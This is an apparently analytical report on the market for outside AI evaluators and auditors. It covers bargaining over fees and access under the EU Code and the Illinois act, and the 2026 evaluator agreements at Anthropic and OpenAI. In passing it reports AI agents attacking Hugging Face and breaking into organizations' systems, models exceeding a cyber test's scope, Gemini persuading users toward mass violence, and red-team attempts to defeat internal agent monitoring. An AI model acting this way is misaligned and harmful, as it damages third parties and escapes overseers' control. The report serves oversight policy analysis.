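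The effect of a fine also depends on when the developer risks incurring it. Muthoo gives the example of a thief who steals $1 million and is caught by a corrupt policeman. If both are equally patient, they split the money equally, however harsh the thief's punishment would otherwise be. The policeman gets nothing if he reports the thief, so his threat to do so isn't credible. An assessor that walks out of a negotiation also gets nothing. If the developer risked a penalty only when one side walked out, it could safely ignore the assessor's threat to leave. With no rival, the price would stay at $1.25 million despite the penalty.

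The higher price of $1.75 million makes more sense when the two sides might miss a deadline even though both want a deal. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) distinguishes two reasons why negotiators want to settle: they are impatient, or they fear that the talks will break down. A penalty that falls due on a fixed date makes the developer fear a breakdown more, which gives the assessor some bargaining power even if the assessor would never walk out on purpose.

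On timing, the EU Code is better for assessors than the Illinois act. An EU evaluation normally has to take place before the model goes on the market, so a developer that argues over terms may have to delay its launch. An Illinois audit isn't tied to a launch, so the developer can take its time. In the haggling model, the more patient side gets more. If delay reduces the value of a deal three times as fast for the developer as for the evaluator, the evaluator gets about three-quarters of the gain. With no penalty and no rival, the price in the example would be $1.375 million rather than $1.25 million. But a small evaluator that needs a contract to pay its staff may be in a greater hurry than a developer with billions in revenue.

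Daily fines, like those in New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0, would make delay much more expensive. In one version of the haggling model, each side loses a fixed sum in every round without a deal. Binmore and colleagues report in their survey that the side that loses less per round gets nearly all of the gain. A developer that loses $1 million a day would almost certainly lose more than its examiner. In theory, the only licensed examiner in the state could therefore demand almost the full value of a deal to the developer. If a second examiner had a license and free time, the first could charge no more than the second one's price.

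### Qualification rules and freedom to switch

A qualification rule raises fees if it makes a cheaper rival unusable. Suppose the state disqualifies the $1.2 million rival and the next cheapest asks for $1.6 million. The fee rises by $400,000 if the developer must buy an assessment, but by only $50,000 if it can do without one. Licensing would therefore raise fees more under the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, which would require very large developers to use licensed assessors, than under California's voluntary scheme. The Illinois competence rule probably has a small effect, because the developer initially decides who meets it.

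Higher fees don't always mean a stronger bargaining position for assessors. Suppose new security and record-keeping rules cost every assessor an extra $200,000. The first assessor's cost rises from $1 million to $1.2 million, and its rival's price rises from $1.2 million to $1.4 million. The first assessor can now charge $1.4 million, but its profit is still $200,000, and the developer can replace it just as easily.

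A developer's freedom to switch auditors matters most after the first year. The Illinois act doesn't limit it, so the developer can threaten to hire the rival whenever the contract comes up for renewal. But switching costs money because staff have to explain the company's systems to the new auditor. If this costs $300,000 and the rival charges $1.2 million, the existing auditor can charge up to $1.5 million before the developer prefers the rival.

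This gives the auditor a better price but may make it less independent. Its yearly profit rises from $200,000 to $500,000, so it has more to lose if a critical report still leads the developer to switch auditors. A law that protected the auditor from dismissal for several years would protect its independence better than a higher fee would, at least until the end of the term.

### What the model leaves out

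The model treats assessors as interchangeable, which they aren't. Suppose customers trust the first assessor so much that its report is worth $400,000 more to the developer than the rival's. With the legal duty, the first assessor can charge up to $1.6 million. If the law didn't require publication, the assessor could insist on it and still charge up to $1.1 million, slightly more than its cost. A good reputation can therefore partly replace a legal minimum. However, a developer with something to hide might avoid such an assessor and prefer one known for asking few questions.

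Assessors can use their reputation to commit themselves in advance. Muthoo borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which union leaders persuade their members to expect a $2 wage. The leaders would then lose their positions if they accepted $1.60, so the employer may give in. An assessor could similarly announce that it will never sign a contract that lets a developer block publication. The announcement helps only if breaking it would harm the assessor, and it does little if the developer can turn to a rival that has made no such promise. It can also lead to a stalemate if the developer has publicly promised its investors the opposite. A law that binds every assessor to the same rule would leave the developer no such rival.

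The example also covers only one deal, while real developers and assessors often expect to deal with each other again. An assessor might accept a bad contract this year in the hope of a better one next year. A developer might offer fair terms so that other good assessors will work with it later, though this is less likely if its contracts are confidential and those assessors never learn how it behaved.

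Finally, some assessors refuse payment. If donors cover METR's costs, the formula for the price doesn't apply, but METR still has to bargain over access and publication. Suppose an outside report is worth only $300,000 to a developer, publication costs it $500,000, and METR insists on publishing. Without a legal duty, the developer would turn METR down even though the work is free. If the developer were sure to face a $1 million penalty for going without an assessment, it would accept, because publication would cost it less than either the penalty or the rival's $1.2 million fee. So a legal duty can improve METR's terms even though METR charges no fee. But the law would have to cover the model tests that METR does, and the Illinois audit duty does not.

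Offering free work also gives an evaluator little leverage with companies this large. Saving $1.2 million would do little to persuade a developer to risk a published finding that could cost it $50 million in sales, as long as it could hire another evaluator that wouldn't publish. METR would gain more from a rule that let every evaluator publish than from one that made developers hire more evaluators.

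## How much new work do the laws create, and who gets it?

About eight companies will probably need outside assessors under the EU Code, the Illinois act or both. Assessors have attracted far more money in 2026 than demand from so few customers would explain, and most of the known money came from donors, investors and one developer, Anthropic. The Illinois audits will add some work from 2028, but mainly for auditors rather than the evaluators who test models.

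### How many developers have to buy?

The Commission's list of 21 companies, plus xAI for the safety chapter alone, overstates the demand for evaluators. A company may sign the safety chapter without having or planning a systemic-risk model, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, is on the list but unlikely to need an outside test for biological weapons risk. The list also hasn't grown since August 2025, when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 early signatories.

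A better guide is which companies publish a safety policy for frontier models, since a company has little reason to write one unless it expects to build such models. Six of the companies on METR's list of these policies have signed the safety chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral is a likely seventh, because the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes it among nine leading companies. IBM and Cohere might also qualify. Seven buyers would be near the low end of the 5 to 15 that the Code's drafters expected.

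Illinois has no official list of the developers its act covers. Capitol News Illinois, a news service that covers the state government, names Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as examples, and Tech Jacks Solutions, a less authoritative source, adds Google. The act probably also covers xAI, because its revenue threshold includes companies under common control, so the revenue of Elon Musk's SpaceX should count toward xAI's total.

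Amazon and Microsoft easily pass the revenue test, but the act covers only companies that train a large enough model themselves. Selling access to a model from OpenAI or Anthropic isn't enough. Only a handful of models exceed the act's threshold of 10^26 operations today, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

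| Developer | Signed the EU safety chapter? | Illinois audit from 2028? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Yes | Very likely |
| xAI | Yes | Likely |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Only if they train a large enough model |
| Mistral | Yes | Doubtful |
| Meta | No | Very likely |

Chinese developers could add to the Illinois total. Crowell & Moring reads the state laws as covering any developer whose models people in the state can use, which might include Alibaba. Latham & Watkins reads the Illinois act a little more narrowly, as covering developers that build, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly within the state. On either reading, Illinois would find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no American business.

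At least four companies are in both groups, or six if Amazon and Microsoft meet the Illinois thresholds. An assessor that sells both services will therefore have mostly the same customers for each. If it upsets OpenAI with a critical audit in Illinois, it might also lose OpenAI's evaluation work in Europe. Doing both jobs for one developer would also create a conflict of interest, because an Illinois auditor has to check whether the developer used third parties as its framework promised, and the auditor would be one of those third parties.

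Illinois and the EU differ more in the amount of work they require than in the number of customers they create. Illinois requires one audit per developer per year, so five to seven developers would need five to seven audits. If each audit cost $2 million, an invented figure, the Illinois market would be worth $10 million to $14 million a year. In the EU, the work depends on the number of models and risks. If seven signatories each released two models a year that didn't qualify for an exemption, evaluators would have to assess 14 models for four risks each, or 56 combinations of model and risk.

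Demand could also grow faster in the EU than in Illinois. Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the same few companies build most of them, evaluators will have many more models to test in Europe, while Illinois auditors will have longer audits but hardly any new clients.

### Did outside testing change after the Code took effect?

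Nobody appears to have published a study of whether signatories comply with the Code's evaluation clause. The closest is *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, in which Oxford researchers compared the public documents of more than a dozen companies with a draft of the Code. They say they did not judge legal compliance, and the study covers practices from before the duties began. Signatories send the Model Reports that would show whether they comply to the AI Office, and usually don't have to publish them.

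The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) covers one model from each of eight developers, using company documents and survey answers. All four signatories in the sample (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI) reported outside testing. Of the four non-signatories, only China's Z.ai did, and its evaluator was an academy under the country's industry ministry. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

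The timing makes this weak evidence for the Code. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 came out before the duties began on 2 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after that date, so most of the outside testing must have taken place earlier. Companies that already used outside evaluators were probably more willing to sign a code that required them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, is a better test of what changed. The table shows which evaluators the institute's 2025 survey names for each of the Code's four risks:

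| Risk | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | SecureBio, CAISI, UK AI Security Institute | None named | Unnamed organizations |
| Cyberattacks | Pattern Labs, CAISI, UK AI Security Institute | None named | Unnamed organizations |
| Loss of control | METR, Apollo Research | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Unnamed organizations |
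| Manipulation | None named | None named | Possibly, as part of "societal risk" |

OpenAI used nine outside organizations in all. Besides those in the table, Gray Swan and FAR.AI tried to break the model's safeguards, and Microsoft tested for several kinds of harm, including psychosocial ones. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it would struggle to meet the Code's definition of an independent evaluator.

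Anthropic's list of evaluators didn't grow under the newer duties. The two named for Claude Sonnet 4.5 both looked for misalignment, such as deception or attempts at self-preservation. For the other three risks, Anthropic may have considered the model similarly safe to an earlier one, which would have exempted it from outside tests, or it may have used evaluators that the institute didn't record. The survey doesn't record any company invoking either exemption, but a signatory has to justify an exemption only to the AI Office. An outsider who sees no evaluator named for cyberattacks therefore can't tell whether the company was exempt or broke its commitment.

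The public record for 2026 is less complete. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. According to the references in Charnock and colleagues, the system card for GPT-6 Astra has a chapter on an outside evaluation of the model's "monitorability", roughly how well people can spot misbehavior by watching it. These tests mostly concern autonomy and loss of control, areas where OpenAI and Anthropic both already had named evaluators in 2025.

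The Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades don't closely match the list of signatories either. Its panel gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, a category in which half the indicators concern external testing. Mistral, which has signed the Code, got an F, lower than the D+ for Meta, which hasn't. Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, so it may have done testing that the panel couldn't see. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could enforce the duties, so the grades are a poor guide to what the threat of fines might achieve. They do suggest that signing alone changed little in the first ten months.

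### Where the money went

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to the tax filing that CNBC (2026) cites. The figures aren't quite comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. If they spread the $71 million over three years, METR would receive about $24 million a year, less than twice its 2024 total. The sum is still far more than METR had planned for. It said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million altogether.

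METR now seems to lack people more than money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that it has fewer than 50 full-time staff and that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) does mention new researchers from leading PhD programs and an experienced chief operating officer. But developers want similar people and can pay them more. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) describes a wave of outside experts joining AI companies and notes that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of some US professors.

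This shortage gives METR some leverage, since a developer that wants METR's name on a report can't easily find a substitute. METR doesn't accept fees from developers, so it can't use that leverage to raise its price, only to choose the projects with the best access or the greatest value to the public.

Vals AI, a for-profit startup, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, its chief executive told CNBC. This growth is weak evidence that the mandates have created a market. Vals builds benchmarks that measure how well models perform tasks in particular industries, and businesses want those results when choosing a model, whatever the law requires. Neither the EU evaluation clause nor the Illinois audit is about that kind of performance.

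The largest sum comes from Anthropic's partnership with Accenture. Each company expects to invest $1 billion over five years, which would average $400 million a year in total, about 30 times the value of seven Illinois audits at the invented price of $2 million each. Much of the money may go into staff and tools rather than fees, and the companies could change their plans. Accenture also expects to work with other AI developers, according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*, which would make it less dependent on Anthropic.

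Accenture's arrival doesn't show that accountants are taking over the field, because Accenture is a consulting company, though CNBC describes it as one of the larger "accounting and auditing firms". The Illinois bill's House sponsor said large accounting firms could do the audits, but none appears to have announced an investment comparable to Accenture's.

Large consultancies may also face tougher questions about independence than nonprofits. In a September letter reported by The Straits Times, more than 100 AI researchers called for evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies. Accenture, which helps businesses and governments deploy AI, could fail this test if that work involved a significant deal with a developer it evaluates. If lawmakers adopted this rule, specialists would get more of the work, provided they had enough staff.

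### Did the mandates cause the growth?

The Code can't explain most of this growth. Its duties had already applied for a year when evaluators were still, in CNBC's words, in a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry. Interest rose sharply in August and September 2026. The start of the Commission's enforcement powers on 2 August might have contributed, but so might several other events that summer.

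Security incidents were the most obvious pressure for outside evaluation apart from the laws. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organizations' systems during testing. Over a thousand employees of frontier AI companies then signed a statement about the risk of losing control of such systems, according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. In September Amodei promised to embed evaluators at Anthropic, and the company presented the Accenture deal as a step toward keeping that promise rather than as a response to a legal duty. President Trump's voluntary accord with technology companies later that month also encouraged them to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

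The incidents are a less convincing explanation for METR's funding. METR began its six months of fundraising in about February, and most of that period came before the Hugging Face attack. Some large donors may have given only in the final weeks, but others could have been reacting to the models themselves. In April, for instance, Anthropic reported that its Mythos system could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. METR also had major philanthropic support well before any mandate, including from the Audacious Project in October 2024.

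Federal control of model releases is another possible cause. Hashim reports that in June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet and approved access customer by customer. A developer in that position has a good reason to collect outside evidence that its model is safe. The pressure is legal or political, but it doesn't come from a mandate for independent assessment.

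Expected laws probably matter too, though it is hard to say how much. When Vals announced its funding, Illinois had already passed its act and two members of Congress had introduced the FRONTIER Act. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC he expects an "influx of capital" into the field. Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act and has promoted licensed assessors for over a year, so he has an interest in predicting this. The prediction is still plausible, because a firm that wants to sell audits in 2028 has to hire people before then.

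METR's work in 2026 is a more direct clue. Its list of updates shows eight assessments at individual developers from January to early November, six for Anthropic and two for OpenAI. Only two of the eight tested a new model before release, which is the kind of work the EU clause requires. Four reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and two were attempts to defeat a company's internal system for monitoring its AI agents. METR also ran a broader risk assessment with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, according to Business Standard. Meta took part even though it hasn't signed the Code, so a developer can want METR's work without having committed to buy outside evaluations.

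The EU rules have created some work, but signatories don't always pay for it. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, says the AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce the safety standards alone. It describes a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI for manipulation tests that the AI Office's consortium on the subject will use, and a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a similar project. FAR.AI had already found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, though it refused to endorse the violence itself when asked directly. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests and cut the model's compliance by more than 50 percentage points.

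These grants fill an important gap, since the 2025 survey lists no evaluator for manipulation. The evaluators also don't have to bargain with Google over a fee. But if donors and regulators pay for the tests, a mandate can create a lot of work for evaluators without making developers pay them.

### Will the Illinois money go to accountants?

The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" is the established name for the rules accountants use to audit the financial statements of private companies. The act doesn't define the phrase or mention accountants, so a court might read it more loosely. The accounting profession also has attestation standards, which cover reports on subjects such as a company's compliance with a law and fit this job better. Accounting firms already know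 both sets of standards, while a group like METR would have to learn whichever applied.

AnIntent reports that NetChoice, a technology trade group, shared TechNet's objection that these audits have no recognized standards or certified auditors. If they are right, accounting firms gain an advantage, because a developer that has to show it hired a proper auditor will feel safer with a firm that follows the accounting profession's existing standards than with one that invents its own.

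The act's competence rule helps technical evaluators only slightly. An accounting firm can meet the rule through subcontractors, so some of the money could reach evaluators that way.

The laws would probably create little paid work for technical specialists. Suppose five developers each pay $2 million a year for an audit, and each auditor spends a fifth of its fee on these specialists. They would share $2 million a year, less than 3% of what METR raised in commitments in six months. Most of the audit work would still be checking records, interviewing staff and examining internal controls.

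The main reason for this is that the auditor only has to check whether the developer complied with section 10, which doesn't require anyone to test a model. Deleting the wording about standards wouldn't change that. Evaluators would gain much more if legislators required auditors to repeat a sample of the developer's dangerous-capability tests. Auditors would then need specialists every year, and a developer couldn't avoid the cost by choosing an auditor with no interest in technical work.

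An audit with no technical element might also be too easy to pass. The Future of Life Institute's panel welcomed the Illinois audits as a real way to hold companies accountable, but warned that they would matter only if they were rigorously enforced and did not become "box-ticking exercises".

The audits could make evaluators scarcer. METR already struggles to hire, and from 2028 auditors will want some of the same people to satisfy the competence rule. Suppose an accounting firm hires three biologists from a team of eight that tests models for weapons risk. The remaining five would have a stronger bargaining position but could test fewer models. If a developer in the EU then can't find an available evaluator, it may be able to release its model without one.

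## What terms have evaluators obtained so far?

In late 2026, some evaluators got much better terms than OpenAI's contracts had offered a year earlier, and legal mandates seem to have contributed little to this improvement. At Anthropic, METR now has office space, company laptops and the right to publish its conclusions without prior approval. OpenAI gave four assessors narrower access, in some cases for only a few weeks or months. Each developer picked its own assessors, and neither appears to have promised to keep an assessor that publishes something unwelcome.

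### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited outsiders to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. They had seven questions to answer and could study only the range of dates OpenAI set. OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack were out of scope.

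Within those limits, OpenAI was generous. It gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chain of thought. It also invited them back twice after they raised problems with the data. On the first return visit, they were able to clarify how OpenAI had compiled the data. They then noted in a report that their evidence was incomplete, and on the second visit OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts. An evaluator that can report gaps in its evidence has some leverage, because a developer may prefer to fill those gaps rather than have them published.

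METR says it took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy, but it used roughly $400,000 of free API credits.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotes from the agents' chain of thought to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased some other passages. But OpenAI had agreed from the start to let them describe the scope and terms of the engagement. The report also opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text.

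The investigators admit that they felt some pressure because their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They write that this affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. Their admission is better evidence than Bauer-Kahan's account of what evaluators tell her, because it comes from named evaluators describing their own work. Wijk and colleagues had a public-spirited reason to be tactful, but such a reason could soften a report as much as a selfish one.

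### The September pledges and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that OpenAI would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman promised "employee-like access" to internal systems. Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training and question the people building it, while someone who tests a model just before release may see only the finished product. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed embedded evaluators, but The Straits Times reports that he warned against letting a handful of organizations control oversight.

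On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page list of voluntary commitments. According to National Law Review, the accord calls for four layers of control at each company: internal controls on its models, a team that checks whether those controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them, and a committee of independent directors that oversees the reports from both the team and the external assessor.

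The directors' committee could help an assessor, since managers would find it harder to suppress a critical report that also goes to the board. Otherwise the accord gives assessors very little to bargain with. It doesn't define independence, set qualifications or require anyone to publish the results, and the government doesn't select or approve the assessor. A company could hire a friendly consultant, send the report to its directors and truthfully claim to have kept its commitment. If it hired nobody, it would face bad publicity but no penalty. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the commitments into law later.

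### The first appointments

By December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had named at least six organizations between them, with METR working for both:

| Assessor | Developer | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No prior approval, but Anthropic can redact |
| Accenture | Anthropic | "Comparable to an employee's", with details unsettled in September | Unsettled in September |
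| SecureBio | Anthropic | Narrow reviews | Only with Anthropic's permission |
| METR | OpenAI | Models and records from one large training run | After OpenAI's redactions |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected models, data and staff, for four months | Two reports, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Selected models and alignment tests, for six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
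| Goodfire | OpenAI | Internal models during training | Some findings, though most are for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic pays Accenture, and METR takes no fee from either developer. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's other three assessors accept payment for this work.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is the most generous. Six METR employees can use internal tools much like those Anthropic's risk assessment teams use, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch.

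Anthropic has three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. In October, METR was the only organization at the top level. Anthropic had presented Accenture as a step toward embedding evaluators with access like an employee's, but a month later Accenture had apparently not reached the top level.

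METR's right to publish has been narrower in practice than the October announcement suggested. According to UA.News, Anthropic could ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The assessment may have been done under separate terms from the wider arrangement, which would explain the difference.

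METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, tell readers that Anthropic had made these redactions, and list the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These terms are better than those of METR's June agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol, which let OpenAI legally block any conclusion that relied on non-public information. But readers still can't check most of the reasoning, so they have to trust METR's judgment.

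### What OpenAI's assessors can see

OpenAI announced its four appointments on 16 November. Around the same time, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" of its systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. Zvi noticed that the announcement didn't mention Altman's stronger promise from September.

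Evaluators have much less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo, which studies whether models could secretly work against their developers, can hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI first. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can also withhold information because of security risks, technical difficulties or intellectual property.

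Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a team switched off a monitoring system for a week. If the logs are outside Apollo's scope and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can only tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is sensible because one employee could easily be wrong, but it restricts Apollo's use of the informal knowledge that makes embedding worthwhile.

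OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Some of its caution is justified, because evaluators can have accidents and security problems of their own. In August OpenAI disclosed that its models and another developer's had gone beyond the scope of a cyber test run by the UK's AI Security Institute. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Such incidents are good reasons for background checks and secure laptops, but weaker reasons for OpenAI to choose which of its employees an assessor may question.

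Apollo's terms are still better than those in the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, which required written approval before any publication. OpenAI can now ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The 2025 contracts made their terms confidential, but Apollo has published many of its terms, so the next evaluator to negotiate with OpenAI can ask for at least as much.

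METR's two agreements suggest that an evaluator's reputation alone doesn't determine the terms it gets. Within about a month, the nonprofit got much better terms from Anthropic than from OpenAI, although it had the same staff and refused fees in both cases. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities and design experiments, but only within the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behavior. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behavior, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was smaller.

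Zvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ reports that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that work.

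In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to mean that OpenAI suspected him of leaking intellectual property, and he denies sharing any.

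OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in an open letter about their dismissal. The leaders denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns and declined to give details. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. OpenAI said the misconduct went further.

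The two accounts are partly compatible. Korbak could have believed that he was doing his job while OpenAI believed that he had told METR more than its rules allowed. An outsider would need to see the messages and the rules to judge between the accounts, and neither side appears to have published them. No court, regulator or independent investigator appears to have published a finding.

OpenAI has not pulled back from METR so far, though Korbak and Balesni feared it would use the firings as an excuse to do so. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and in November OpenAI appointed METR again. But all three former employees criticized the November program as a retreat from Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI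 wanted to withdraw quietly.

It is harder to know whether OpenAI's remaining employees have become more reluctant to talk. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues worry OpenAI will search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He is a party to the dispute, and his account is second-hand. Still, an employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong has a reason to tell evaluators as little as possible, even if OpenAI was right to fire them. The list of approved employees may help a little, because the people on it know the company permits them to talk. It doesn't help an employee who has something important to report but isn't on the list.

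### How long does the access last?

OpenAI's first agreements are short. Apollo's team of six has four months, and Transluce has six weeks. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a second study but have not settled its scope. If Transluce's first report embarrassed OpenAI, the company could choose not to go ahead with the second assessment, without formally dismissing anyone.

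Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks more permanent, but there is no public sign that Anthropic has given up the right to end it. According to UA.News, Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access fairly well, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners for an unfavorable report.

If Anthropic cut off METR's access, METR could at least tell the public, which would embarrass a company that has heavily emphasized embedding evaluators. A small commercial evaluator that also lost its income might prefer to leave without saying anything publicly.

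### Attempts to set common terms

Evaluators have made the most progress with the redaction statement, in which they tell readers whether a developer removed anything important. METR used one for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and used similar statements in its reports on the Hugging Face attack and on Anthropic's research. Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions serves the same purpose. Several developers have therefore accepted roughly the same term without a law requiring it, perhaps because it does them little harm if they have nothing embarrassing to remove. Not every evaluator has obtained it, since SecureBio still needs permission to publish at all.

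The researchers' public letter of September asked for much more. The Straits Times counted more than 100 signatories on 18 September, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and Jefferson Public Radio, apparently describing the same letter, later counted more than 200 researchers and evaluators. The letter asks that evaluators:

- not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies
- have no other significant commercial business with them
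- accept no contingent fees
- have full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest.

It also asks developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety employees.

Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, which planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Anthropic's Claude models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* raised this conflict soon after Accenture's appointment. Accenture could put its evaluators in a separate unit, but a harsh report could still damage the joint business, which depends on customers trusting Claude.

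METR is more financially independent, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, object to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This answers the suspicion that Anthropic pays for favorable reports, but not the suspicion that evaluators go easy on people they know well. The letter's rule on conflicts of interest could cover such ties, though deciding which friendships matter would be hard.

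Neither company has fully met the letter's standard on access. Anthropic has given near-employee access to one group, where the letter asks for several, and OpenAI has given it to none. Developers can easily avoid the letter's terms, because the letter urges companies to choose independent evaluators but doesn't appear to commit its signatories to refuse work on weaker terms. A signatory could still accept OpenAI's list of approved employees. If METR, Apollo and Transluce all refused such a list, OpenAI would struggle to find equally respected replacements. But each would give up a chance to examine unreleased models, and OpenAI could still hire a less demanding consultancy.

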